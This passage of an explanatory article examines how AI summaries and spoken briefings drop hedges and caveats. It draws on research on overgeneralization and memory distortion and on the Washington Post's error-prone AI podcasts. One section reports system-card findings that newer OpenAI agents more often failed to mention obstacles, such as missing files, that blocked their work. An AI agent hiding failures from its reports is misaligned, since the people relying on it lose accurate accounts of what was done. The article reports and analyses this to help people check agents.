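# How voice delivery of AI summaries changes decision makers' scrutiny and trust

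## What a spoken AI briefing is and where it can go wrong

In a spoken AI briefing, an AI system gives a short audio account of findings to someone who may act on them. The findings often come from an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own, such as searching files or comparing offers. A purchasing manager might hear in the car what an agent found overnight about two suppliers. The agent could also have sent a written report. Researchers use the term modality for the form in which language is delivered, in this case speech or text.

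Several companies sell spoken AI briefings. Google's assistant Gemini has a Daily Brief, which collects a user's priorities from Gmail, Calendar and other sources. Since August 2026, Gemini Live, the assistant's conversational voice mode, has been able to deliver the brief aloud, which spares the user "the need to read through it all yourself" (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk*). A user who hears the brief and skips the emails depends on what the system included.

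Nobody has published a count of how many people receive spoken AI briefings. Google's Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, reports that 63% of Gemini users talk to it out loud, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. Both figures count people who speak to an AI, and OpenAI's includes dictation, where the answer may come back as text.

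### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent compares suppliers for a manufacturer. Its written report says that supplier B is probably 8 to 12% cheaper than the current supplier, based on three of five quotes. It adds that the other two quotes are out of date and that the warranty file would not open. The spoken briefing is one sentence: "Supplier B is about ten percent cheaper."

The manager does not hear:

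- the word "probably"
- the range of 8 to 12%, which has shrunk to its midpoint
- that the estimate rests on three quotes out of five
- that two quotes are out of date, which is a reason to ask for new ones
- that the agent could not read the warranty terms at all

Most of these are hedges, which are words, numbers or conditions that limit a claim. One hedge, the word "about", remains, but it only makes the figure of ten approximate, and the claim that B is cheaper is now stated as fact.

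The sentence falls short on both faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what the briefing says, and changing "probably is" to "is" goes beyond the source. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary keeps, and this one leaves out the unread warranty file. Neither measure depends on whether the claim is true. Even if B turns out to be exactly ten percent cheaper, the briefing will still have been unfaithful, because the agent's evidence did not justify that much certainty.

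### From the agent's findings to a decision

The agent's report is already a selection, and if the agent misread a quote, the mistake carries through every later step. In live voice systems, an error can enter even earlier. According to the documentation for Pipecat, a software framework for building voice applications, OpenAI's voice model does not name the task when it hands work to an agent. The agent infers the request from a transcript of the recent conversation, so it may competently answer a slightly different question.

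The next step is the summary, which cuts the report to its main points. Hedges are easy to cut, and there is experimental evidence that AI summaries drop them. A summary can also add a general claim where the report had only particular cases.

The script is the text that software will turn into speech. Tables, links and brackets do not work well when read aloud, so the person or model writing the script has to recast them. For example, "8 to 12%" becomes "about ten percent" because it is easier to follow by ear. The writer also adds linking phrases, an opening and an order of importance that the report may not have had. Some systems write the summary and the script in a single step. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes sample code that passes a user's question to Codex, the company's coding agent, with the instruction "Reply in two short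 spoken sentences." An application built this way does not have to produce a longer written answer for the user to open.

Speech then adds prosody: pitch, loudness, speed, stress and pauses. A voice can stress the word "probably" or rush through it, and the transcript will look the same. It can also sound warmer or more certain than the script justifies. Vendors compete on expressiveness. A banner above *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), a post by the speech-software company ElevenLabs, advertises the company's newest model as "our most emotive model yet".

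Speech is transient, so a listener cannot go back over aassertion as easily as a reader can reread text. Had the briefing mentioned the three quotes out of five, the manager would have had to remember the detail or rewind. Listeners also add assumptions of their own. A manager who hears nothing about the warranty may assume that somebody checked it.

At the last step, the manager signs with B, asks for fresh quotes, or opens the full report. The manager might still learn of the missing qualifications, but only in the last two cases.

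### How much fits into a minute

Speaking rate sets a hard limit on the script. VirtualSpeech's *Average Speaking Rate and Words per Minute (Data)*, a training company's page, credits the National Center for Voice and Speech with an average of about 150 words a minute for conversation in American English. A public-speaking textbook, Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*, gives 120 to 150. At the higher rate, a one-minute briefing on a 3,000-word report works out as follows:

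1 minute × 150 words a minute = 150 words

150 ÷ 3,000 = 0.05, or 5%

At 120 words a minute the share is 4%. A two-minute briefing reaches 10%.

Five percent of the words can carry more than 5% of the content, since reports contain repetition and descriptions of method, but the limit still forces a choice between findings and qualifications. "Supplier B is about ten percent cheaper" takes seven words, or just under three seconds. With the qualifications restored, it might become, "Supplier B is probably 8 to 12 percent cheaper, going by three of five quotes. The other two are out of date, and the warranty file wouldn't open." That is 28 words and takes about eleven seconds. One minute therefore has room for five such findings with their qualifications, or 21 without them. A briefing on a single finding should keep the qualifications, while one on a dozen findings has to leave out qualifications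 or findings, or run longer.

Faster playback shortens the briefing without restoring anything cut from the script, but it does weaken the case for cutting so much. In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) had the same participants read and listen to matched texts. Comprehension held up at 270 words a minute, close to the participants' average silent reading speed of 269, and fell steeply at 315. A 3,000-word report takes 20 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute but only about 11 at 270, roughly as long as it takes to read. The experiment measured comprehension and did not test whether people listening at that speed would notice a figure that did not add up.

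### Two ways of making the speech

In the older design, a model writes a script and text-to-speech software reads it in a synthetic voice. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked like this, with another model first transcribing the user's question. OpenAI now describes this chain as slow and stilted, and acknowledges that information could get lost between the models. For example, Sunny K S explains in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?* that the model that wrote the reply saw the user's words but missed cues in how the user had spoken them. The chain has an advantage for briefings because the words exist as text before anyone hears them, so a person or a program can compare them with the report.

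The newer design uses one model that produces audio directly. OpenAI introduced it to ChatGPT in 2024 as Advanced Voice. It doesn't require a separate script, so someone checking the briefing may have only the audio or a transcript of it.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, combines parts of both. OpenAI is removing the two older modes from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December 2026, so most ChatGPT users will hear this design. A voice model holds the conversation, while a separate agent, which OpenAI's developer guide calls the "backend" agent, looks things up, uses tools and completes tasks. The agent sends its answer as text to the voice model, which "may paraphrase" it rather than read it as a script, according to OpenAI's guide to live conversations. Pipecat's documentation also describes the model relaying the text "in its own words". An agent could write "probably 8 to 12 percent,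 on three of five quotes" and the manager could still hear "around ten".

The voice model can also add things. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends instructing the model not to guess a result while the agent is still working, and to wait for the agent before stating a price or confirming a booking. It also warns that a spoken "I'm checking that" doesn't prove that any work has begun. This advice suggests that such errors occur, but the guide doesn't report how often.

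OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, covers disallowed content, testers' attempts to break the safeguards, and dangerous capabilities. It reports no test of whether the spoken words match the work that the agent handed back. Developers could run one themselves by comparing the agent's answer with the text of the spoken response, which the system supplies.

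Gemini Notebook, Google's main product in this area, makes recordings instead of live conversation. Known as NotebookLM until July 2026, it answers questions about documents that a user uploads. More than 30 million people and 600,000 organizations use it (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), though not all of them for audio. Its Audio Overviews are usually a conversation between two AI hosts. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* also lists a format called The Brief, in which one speaker gives a document's key takeaways in under two minutes, and cautions that the audio may contain inaccuracies. Users who listen inside the product can look up quotes and citations at the same time. They can also download the audio and share it, but anyone who receives only the file has no citations to look up.

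The closest match to the briefings at issue here is in the Gemini app, where users can turn a Deep Research report, which an agent writes after searching the web, into an Audio Overview, according to Google's *Generate Audio Overviews in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft's support pages describe a similar feature for office files in Copilot Notebooks, available to people with work or school accounts. A Microsoft roadmap entry also lists audio as an export format for Researcher, the company's research agent. But a May 2026 notice, which the IT company itelio republished in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), lists only infographics as the new format, so the audio export may not have arrived.

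### Faithfulness, belief and action

Complaints about spoken briefings tend to mix three questions that need different evidence: whether the briefing is faithful to the report, whether listeners believe it more than readers believe the same words, and whether listeners act on its errors more often than readers do.

A checker can test a spoken briefing's faithfulness without listeners by comparing its words with the report and looking for claims that the report does not support.

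Trust is a person's belief that a system or its answer is dependable. More trust is warranted when a briefing is dependable, so the important measure is calibration, the match between a person's confidence in a claim and the chance that it is correct. If the manager is 95% sure that B is cheaper, but claims with that kind of evidence are correct 70% of the time, the manager is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Hedges should help with calibration but don't guarantee it. If a system attaches "probably" to everything it reports, the listener can't tell from the hedges which claims are less reliable.

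Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it is unwarranted when that output is wrong or poorly supported. To measure unwarranted reliance, an experimenter has to plant errors in some briefings and watch what people do. Measuring trust is a poor substitute, because a manager who distrusts the briefing may still sign for lack of time. One route to unwarranted reliance is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it enough or to miss what it fails to report. The unopened warranty file could lead to the second kind of error.

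Scrutiny is whatever a person does to test a claim before acting on it, such as noticing an inconsistency or opening the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied scrutiny in typed conversations with chatbots, using a language model to label what users wrote after each answer. Among 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that a user could have checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The answers often gave users little to inspect. While 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a written web address. The 28.7% is not a baseline for professionals who hear a briefing, because these users were typing, mostly about everyday matters, and the records would not show whether they looked something up elsewhere. The gap between appeals to authority and usable links is still relevant to spoken briefings, which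 can easily include a phrase like "according to the quotes" but need a screen to provide a link.

In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating medical voice systems. Evaluators would check each stage, from whether the system recognizes the patient's words to whether the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it. A critical failure at any stage would block deployment, however good the average result. Hussein calls the framework untested.

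### Why voice mode against text mode is a poor test

In Tom's Guide's *I compared ChatGPT's voice vs text modes side-by-side*, the journalist Amanda Caswell gave ChatGPT three prompts, each by voice and by keyboard: why AI models hallucinate, a weekly meal plan for a family of five, and how to push back in a meeting. The typed answers were long and structured. The spoken answers were brief, and two of them were only a single paragraph. The two meal plans also proposed different meals. Caswell concluded that voice mode tends to give fewer details, examples and caveats.

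This is a useful warning to users, even though it comes from one person's informal trial. It reveals almost nothing about the effect of hearing an answer, because so much else changed along with the sound. Caswell believed the two modes were the same model with a different personality, which was probably wrong. When GPT-Live replaced the voice mode of that period, the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the old mode had run on a GPT-4o-era model, well behind the models that answered typed questions by then.

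Suppose a researcher found that a thousand managers trusted an assistant's spoken answers more than its written ones. The voice might be the reason, or it might be that the spoken answers leave out caveats and so sound more certain. If the managers trusted the spoken answers less, that might also have a cause other than the voice, because shorter answers may seem less thorough. To isolate the effect of the voice, the researcher has to give two groups the same words, one to read and the other to hear. For a company choosing between the two modes for its staff, it is better to compare the answers as the product delivers them, including the difference in length, provided that nobody credits the result to the voice.

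## How written AI summaries lose qualifications

In the Tom's Guide trial, ChatGPT's spoken answers had fewer caveats than its typed ones, but typed AI summaries also leave out caveats from their sources. A spoken briefing made from such a summary lacks those caveats too. Researchers have closely studied one form of this loss, overgeneralization, in which a summary makes a broader claim than its source does.

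### Overgeneralization in summaries of research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten AI models summarize 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full-length clinical articles, then compared 4,900 of the summaries with the originals. Half the abstracts came from medical journals such as The Lancet and half from broader journals such as Nature. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

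Two coders read the claims about results in each text. They marked a text as "generalized" if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- any other present-tense claim about results, since the past tense confines a finding to the people in the study
- a recommendation, such as advising a therapy when the source only described its effect

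A third researcher coded 100 of the texts by the same rules, without knowing who or what had written them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The coders judged each summary against its original, not whether broad claims were true or justified, so a summary could repeat a sweeping claim from its source without penalty.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means they did not try that request with that model.

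| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the second column except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and so think of it more, but they have not tested the idea. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%. Developers can often change this setting,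 but many chat apps don't offer it to their users.

The paper recommends Claude for summarizing science because none of the three Claude models generalized significantly more or less often than the original abstracts. This is weak reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized summaries where the originals had 20. The paper counts ChatGPT-4.5, which produced 41, among the models that overgeneralized.

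People who write about science exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also examined human summaries of the 100 clinical articles. These came from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. Odds are the chance that a summary contains such a conclusion divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio is larger than the ratio of the shares. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, for instance, about 76% of the AI summaries would have, which is not quite double. The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude model. Journal Watch is also a demanding standard, and a university press office might have done worse.

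### What the count includes and misses

These figures largely reflect verb tense. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so nearly every text the coders marked as generalized must have contained a present-tense claim. The paper breaks the changes down by type for the four older models. Under every request, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that switched from past to present tense.

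Some of the changes in the count are therefore mild. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but kept the comparison group and the type of patient. The count also leaves out some serious changes, because an abstract with one present-tense claim already counted as "generalized" before it was summarized. Given a simple request, GPT-4 Turbo replaced a quantified claim with a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries, but only 41 summaries entered the count.

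The abstract of a diabetes trial in the sample concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. That sentence leaves out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period. It also leaves out the body mass index result, so a doctor who hoped the drug would also reduce a patient's weight would not learn that it didn't.

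Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers could have their systems rewrite requests so that summaries report results in the past tense. That would lower the score and stop a summary from presenting an old result as a standing fact, but it would not restore the missing dose. "Dulaglutide was effective and safe" leaves out nearly as much as the same sentence in the present tense.

Companies now use much newer models, so none of these percentages is a current error rate. Within the study, newer models generally did worse, contrary to the usual expectation. The LLaMA figure rose from 51 to 89 percent between versions, and the Claude figures rose from 19 to 31 to 40 percent. OpenAI's models went from 34 to 50 to 65 percent, then fell to 41. One explanation in the paper is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer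 to a careful one. If so, the problem could persist as long as raters prefer such answers, but the study did not test this explanation. The 2026 evidence below concerns omissions, which the coding rules did not cover, and it gives no reason to think that newer models have stopped making them.

### Five ways to lose a hedge

Overgeneralization covers only some of the ways a claim can lose its qualifications. In this invented example, an agent reports on a leaking pump to a factory manager.

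| What happens | The agent's report | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| The summary deletes a hedge | The leak is probably in the valve. | The leak is in the valve. |
| A range becomes a point | Repairs will take four to nine days. | Repairs will take about a week. |
| The past becomes a general present | The pump ran without faults in March. | The pump runs without faults. |
| A condition drops out | The pump is safe to run below 60°C. | The pump is safe to run. |
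| A missing check goes unmentioned | The main pump passed inspection. Nobody tested the backup. | The main pump passed inspection. |

Replacing a range with a single number can hide a risk, even though it looks like the least harmful change. "About a week" is a fair middle estimate, but if the factory has seven days of stock, the manager needs to know that it could take nine.

Counting hedge words would catch the deleted "probably" but little else. It could also mislead, because a summary can keep a hedge word while broadening the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the broad claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". In one of their examples, a trial compared aspirin with another drug, enoxaparin, in patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, and counted blood clots within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective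 than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, which keeps the hedge but omits the 90-day limit.

The omission of the untested backup is harder to catch because the main pump did pass and nothing in the summary is wrong. A checker who goes through the summary sentence by sentence will find support for all of it in the report, so the summary can still get a perfect score on the kind of faithfulness measure that researchers have computed for podcast scripts. To find the omission, the checker has to start from the report and look for what the summary left out. Even that fails if the agent never wrote down that the backup was untested.

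### A misleading summary can change what people remember

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) first measured how often AI summaries of a simple event go wrong. It then tested a version of the assumption that people who already know the material, such as those who attended a meeting, will notice errors in a summary of it.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers used two animated clips of a car accident. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, but one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a total of 20 summaries. They asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words each time.

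Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. Sixty percent of them added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. Lack of space can't explain the omissions, because the clip lasts 25 seconds and 300 words take two minutes to read aloud.

The 95% figure should not be applied to summaries of documents, though. One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the roadway, which suggests that the model misread the video and so could not have reported the collision. Summarizing an agent's written report doesn't require interpreting video. The sample was also small, with two nearly identical clips and one form of request.

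According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 331 people took part in the second part of the study. They watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, which for some of them named the wrong sign. Everyone then took a two-choice recognition test that asked, among other things, whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one, slightly worse than guessing. It made no difference whether the researchers told participants that an AI or a person had written the summary, or how much participants trusted AI in general.

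The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign while keeping it otherwise plausible, as SmarterArticles points out. These were not the summaries that left out the collision, so the experiment shows the effect of a false detail but can't show whether people forget a collision that a summary omits. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the summary overwrote a memory, because some participants may never have noticed the sign and trusted the text. Either way, a company that relies on employees to catch errors in AI summaries faces much the same problem, because the person who was there repeats the mistake.

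The participants read their summaries, had no decision to make, and watched an animation instead of doing their jobs. The result also matters less for the many people who hear an agent's briefing without ever having seen the underlying material, because they have no memory of it to distort. But a manager who read on Monday that supplier B was "probably 8 to 12%" cheaper, and who hears "about ten percent" on the way to Thursday's meeting, may go in remembering ten. Hearing the figure so close to the meeting could make this worse. In a 1978 series of experiments with slides of a similar accident, which SmarterArticles recounts, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns found that misleading information misled people more when it came just before the memory test than when it came straight after the event.

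### What agents leave out of their own reports

The summaries discussed so far lost something that was in the source. With agents, the source itself may have a gap. If an agent can't open a file, run a test or reach a website and doesn't mention it, no later step can put that information back.

OpenAI tests its models for this. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a part on deceptive interactions with users, with tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's November announcement of two newer models, reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work,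 such as a missing file.

OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This seems at odds with the finding that asking for accuracy made science summaries worse, but the two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't strictly conflict. The kind of instruction may also matter. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" gives a model no specific task, unlike "list every file you could not open", which should produce something a reader can check. This explanation isn't established, but a company has little to lose by making its instructions for a briefing agent specific.

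The heading "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests a motive, but a listener can't judge the agent's motive and doesn't need to. A manager who signs with supplier B without knowing that the agent couldn't read the warranty terms is in the same position whether the agent concealed the problem or just moved on to the next file.

News of the result also lost a qualification as it spread. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a headline from the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen notes that the headline omits what the model is compared with. It also omits the starting rate, and a rise from 1% to 2% would call for a different response from a rise from 30% to 60%. When an agent reports that the work is done, Owen advises programmers to run the tests and read the changes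 before accepting them.

For a spoken briefing, the equivalent is to check it against the agent's log, which records what the agent searched, opened and ran. Failed steps usually appear in the log, so a program could collect the errors and flag any that the report doesn't mention. Comparing the briefing with the report can't reveal something the agent left out of both.

### When an omission does harm

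A summary has to leave out some of a report's qualifications to stay short, so not every omission is a fault. Someone with five minutes before a meeting will get more from a good summary than from the first few pages of the full report.

Reading a summary saves time but can leave people knowing less, even when the summary contains no errors. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who learned about a topic from a chatbot's digests were faster than those who used a web search, but they could give fewer concrete facts afterwards. They then wrote advice on the topic, which raters found less informative and less worth following. The effort of searching may have helped the other group learn, so missing details in the digests may not fully explain the difference.

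One answer to the objection is to count an omission as harmful if the missing qualification would have changed the decision, including the decision whether to look further. For example, a manager who learns that the agent could not open the warranty file may still prefer supplier B but ask to see the terms before signing, and that counts as a change.

A little arithmetic shows why the answer depends on the stakes as well as on the wording. Suppose that switching to B saves $40,000 if B really is cheaper and loses $60,000 if it isn't. If p is the probability that B is cheaper, switching breaks even when:

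p × 40,000 = (1 − p) × 60,000, which gives p = 0.6

A manager who hears the flat claim may be 95% sure of it, and one who hears the qualifications 70% sure. Both figures are above the 60% break-even point, so both managers should sign, and leaving out the qualifications did no harm. But if a failed switch would lose $120,000, the break-even point rises to 75%. Only the manager who did not hear the qualifications then signs, so leaving them out is harmful.

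This assumes that listeners pay some attention to the hedges they hear. The test is also awkward to apply, because whoever writes the summary, whether a person or a model, has to know what the listener is going to decide, and a request to "summarize this report" doesn't provide that. If someone forwards the briefing, a colleague may use it for a decision the writer never considered.

Omissions can also change a decision together when neither would alone. Suppose the break-even point is 75%, and hearing either of two omitted qualifications would lower the manager's confidence to 80%, while hearing both would lower it to 70%. A checker who considers each omission separately would pass both, even though the manager would not sign after hearing both qualifications. The checker should restore all the missing qualifications before asking whether the manager would still sign.

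As with faithfulness, a lucky outcome makes no difference: the omission was harmful even if B turns out to be cheaper.

By this test, the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted differ in importance. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" would hardly alter a doctor's decision to refer a patient for weight-loss surgery, but leaving out that dulaglutide had no effect on body mass index could well alter a prescription. They counted summaries with either kind of change equally, so 89 of LLaMA 3.3's 100 summaries containing a generalized conclusion doesn't mean that 89 would have misled a doctor. Finding out how many would requires someone who knows what doctors use such summaries for.

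There is some direct evidence that AI summaries can change people's choices, but it comes from shoppers. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy a product in 83.7% of cases after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. The gap of 31 percentage points is large, although people who say they would buy a product may not actually do so. The researchers also found that AI summaries changed the tone of their sources, relied more heavily on the earlier parts of a text and contained invented details, so missing reservations are only one possible cause of the gap.

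## The Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post began turning its articles into short podcasts that an AI system wrote and voiced for each listener. Staff found errors almost at once, and a leaked internal review showed that most scripts had failed the paper's own tests. Like an AI agent that reports its findings to managers by voice, the Post's system summarizes a written source, writes a script and voices it. But the case applies only partly to those managers, because the podcasts deliver news to the public.

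### How the podcast worked

The Post released "Your Personal Podcast" to registered users of its mobile app on 10 December. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, an episode combined about four stories, each under two minutes long. The app chose the stories based on the topics a user followed and what they had read and heard. Two AI hosts took turns summarizing them in a casual conversation. Users could also pick the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. At 150 words a minute, an episode of that length has room for 150 to 300 words on each of four stories.

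Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, told NPR that one language model turned an article into a short script and a second model checked it for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). The system then put together the final script, and a synthetic voice read it.

Kattleman mentioned no human editor. Editors could hardly have read every episode, because each user got a different one and the selection of stories changed during the day. They could have checked the script for each story once if the system reused it across episodes, but it isn't clear whether the system did this.

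### The errors staff reported

By early Thursday, the day after the launch, employees were raising alarms in the newsroom's Slack channel for standards, according to Darcy (2025), in *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'*. That afternoon the news site Semafor published an account based on four people at the paper. They described several kinds of error, as Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports:

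- mispronounced words
- invented quotes
- real quotes credited to the wrong person
- added commentary, including a source's view presented as the Post's own position

Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, told staff that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that the Post should pull the tool immediately.

These accounts show that the errors happened, but not how often. The four sources gave no counts, and Tani doesn't print any of the faulty passages beside the original articles.

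### What the 68% to 84% failure rate measures

Three days later, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reported the results of internal tests that the Post had run before the launch. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed.

Testers marked each script as a pass or a fail, which the newsroom treated as publishable or not. A script with one serious error therefore counted the same as a script with ten. The company also told testers to fail a script when in doubt, "as a precaution", because it wanted the fullest possible list of problems. That was sensible before a launch, but it raises the failure rate.

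The share of false claims could be far lower than the share of failed scripts. Suppose that a script makes 40 statements, that each has the same independent chance e of being wrong, and that one wrong statement fails the script. If 68% of scripts fail, 32% contain no wrong statement:

(1 − e)^40 = 0.32, which gives e ≈ 0.028

Under these assumptions, a little under 3% of the statements are wrong. With a failure rate of 84%, the share is about 4.5%. The true share is higher if errors tend to cluster in the same scripts, and lower if testers failed many scripts out of caution.

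Even with a low error rate per statement, a regular listener could have heard an unpublishable episode most days. Tani doesn't specify whether the scripts that testers read covered whole episodes or single stories. If they covered whole episodes, and the released ones were no better, someone who listened daily would have heard five or six unpublishable episodes a week. If each covered one story, and 68% of stories failed independently, about 99% of four-story episodes would have contained at least one failure.

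Tani also gives only the range, not the order of the rounds or the number of scripts. Without the order, the tool may have been getting better or worse. If each round had 25 scripts, the gap between 68% and 84% would be only four scripts. There is also no figure for human writers, whose drafts contain errors too, although an editor normally reads them before publication.

Kattleman told Digiday that the product team had also built a scoring algorithm covering factual accuracy, the tone of the voices, attribution and how engaging the podcast was. These aims can conflict, since a host can make a story livelier by leaving out an attribution such as "according to the ministry". Scoring each claim in a script, as some researchers do, would measure faithfulness separately from the other qualities.

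### The decision to release it anyway

The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt, the instructions given to the model, were unlikely to help much and could add new risks. Similarly, Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy usually made overgeneralization more common in science summaries.

The company's product review team still recommended releasing the podcast. It proposed labeling it as a work in progress that could contain errors, and working with the newsroom to "iterate through the remaining issues". The plan to iterate is consistent with the review if the team had bigger changes in mind, such as a different model or a program that looks up every quote in the article, but Tani doesn't report any plan for such changes.

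A Post spokesperson defended the release as the normal way to build a digital product, in which a company designs a prototype, develops it, offers it as a beta (a public test version), and launches it fully only if customers like it. In an interview recorded before the release, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, said on the media podcast The Rebooting that for people in technology, getting something slightly wrong "is not the end of the world", while people in media often treat it as if it were. He said he saw both sides.

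The argument for a beta is strongest when users can recognize and report faults. Listeners can notice a broken playback button, but they can't tell that a quote is invented without opening the article. The company's measures of success wouldn't reveal invented quotes either. Kattleman planned to track how often listeners returned and how much they engaged, so a listener who enjoyed an episode with an invented quote and came back the next day would count as a success. The company also didn't need the public to find these faults, because its own testers had already judged most scripts unpublishable.

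A note in the app advised users to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material, Chappell reports. This is hard to do while driving or running, and Kattleman wanted the podcast to appeal to younger listeners on the go. The Washington Post Guild, a union representing newsroom employees and other staff, pointed out that the paper corrects errors in its articles and asked why it would support a technology held to "a different, lower standard". Corrections are also harder to deliver for personalized audio. The paper can correct an article for everyone who opens it later, but to correct an episode it would have to reach the particular people who had already heard it.

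### Script, attribution and speech

The reported errors need different checks depending on which step in the system produced them. The published accounts don't identify that step for any of the errors, so the middle column of this table is an inference from the descriptions.

| Error | Likely origin | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quote | Script | Search the article for the words |
| Added commentary | Script | Look for opinions that the article doesn't contain |
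| Real quote, wrong speaker | Attribution | Check who said it in the article |
| Source's view given as the Post's | Attribution | Check whether the article states it or quotes it |
| Mispronounced name | Speech | Listen to the audio |

Attribution errors usually start in the script too, but they need a separate check. A program that searches the article for each quote will pass an accurate quote even if the script credits it to the wrong person. The program must also be able to identify the quotes, which a script for a synthetic voice may not mark because the voice doesn't read quotation marks aloud.

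If the second language model checked the released scripts as Kattleman described, it missed some of these errors. It also couldn't catch mispronunciations, because they occur only when the software reads the script aloud. Most mispronunciations are minor, although Chappell notes that the podcast had trouble even with the names of the Post's own journalists.

The voices also produced "ums", "uhs" and long pauses, which Tani found eerie. A person who hesitates before a figure may doubt it, but a synthetic host's hesitation is only a vocal effect, so a listener who takes it for doubt learns nothing about the evidence.

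### How attribution gets lost in audio

Print has marks that show where a quotation begins and ends. Speech has no direct equivalent, and the difference can change who is making a claim. In this invented example, an article could contain either of two versions:

- The union leader said: "The plan is a disaster." It will close 12 clinics.
- The union leader said: "The plan is a disaster. It will close 12 clinics."

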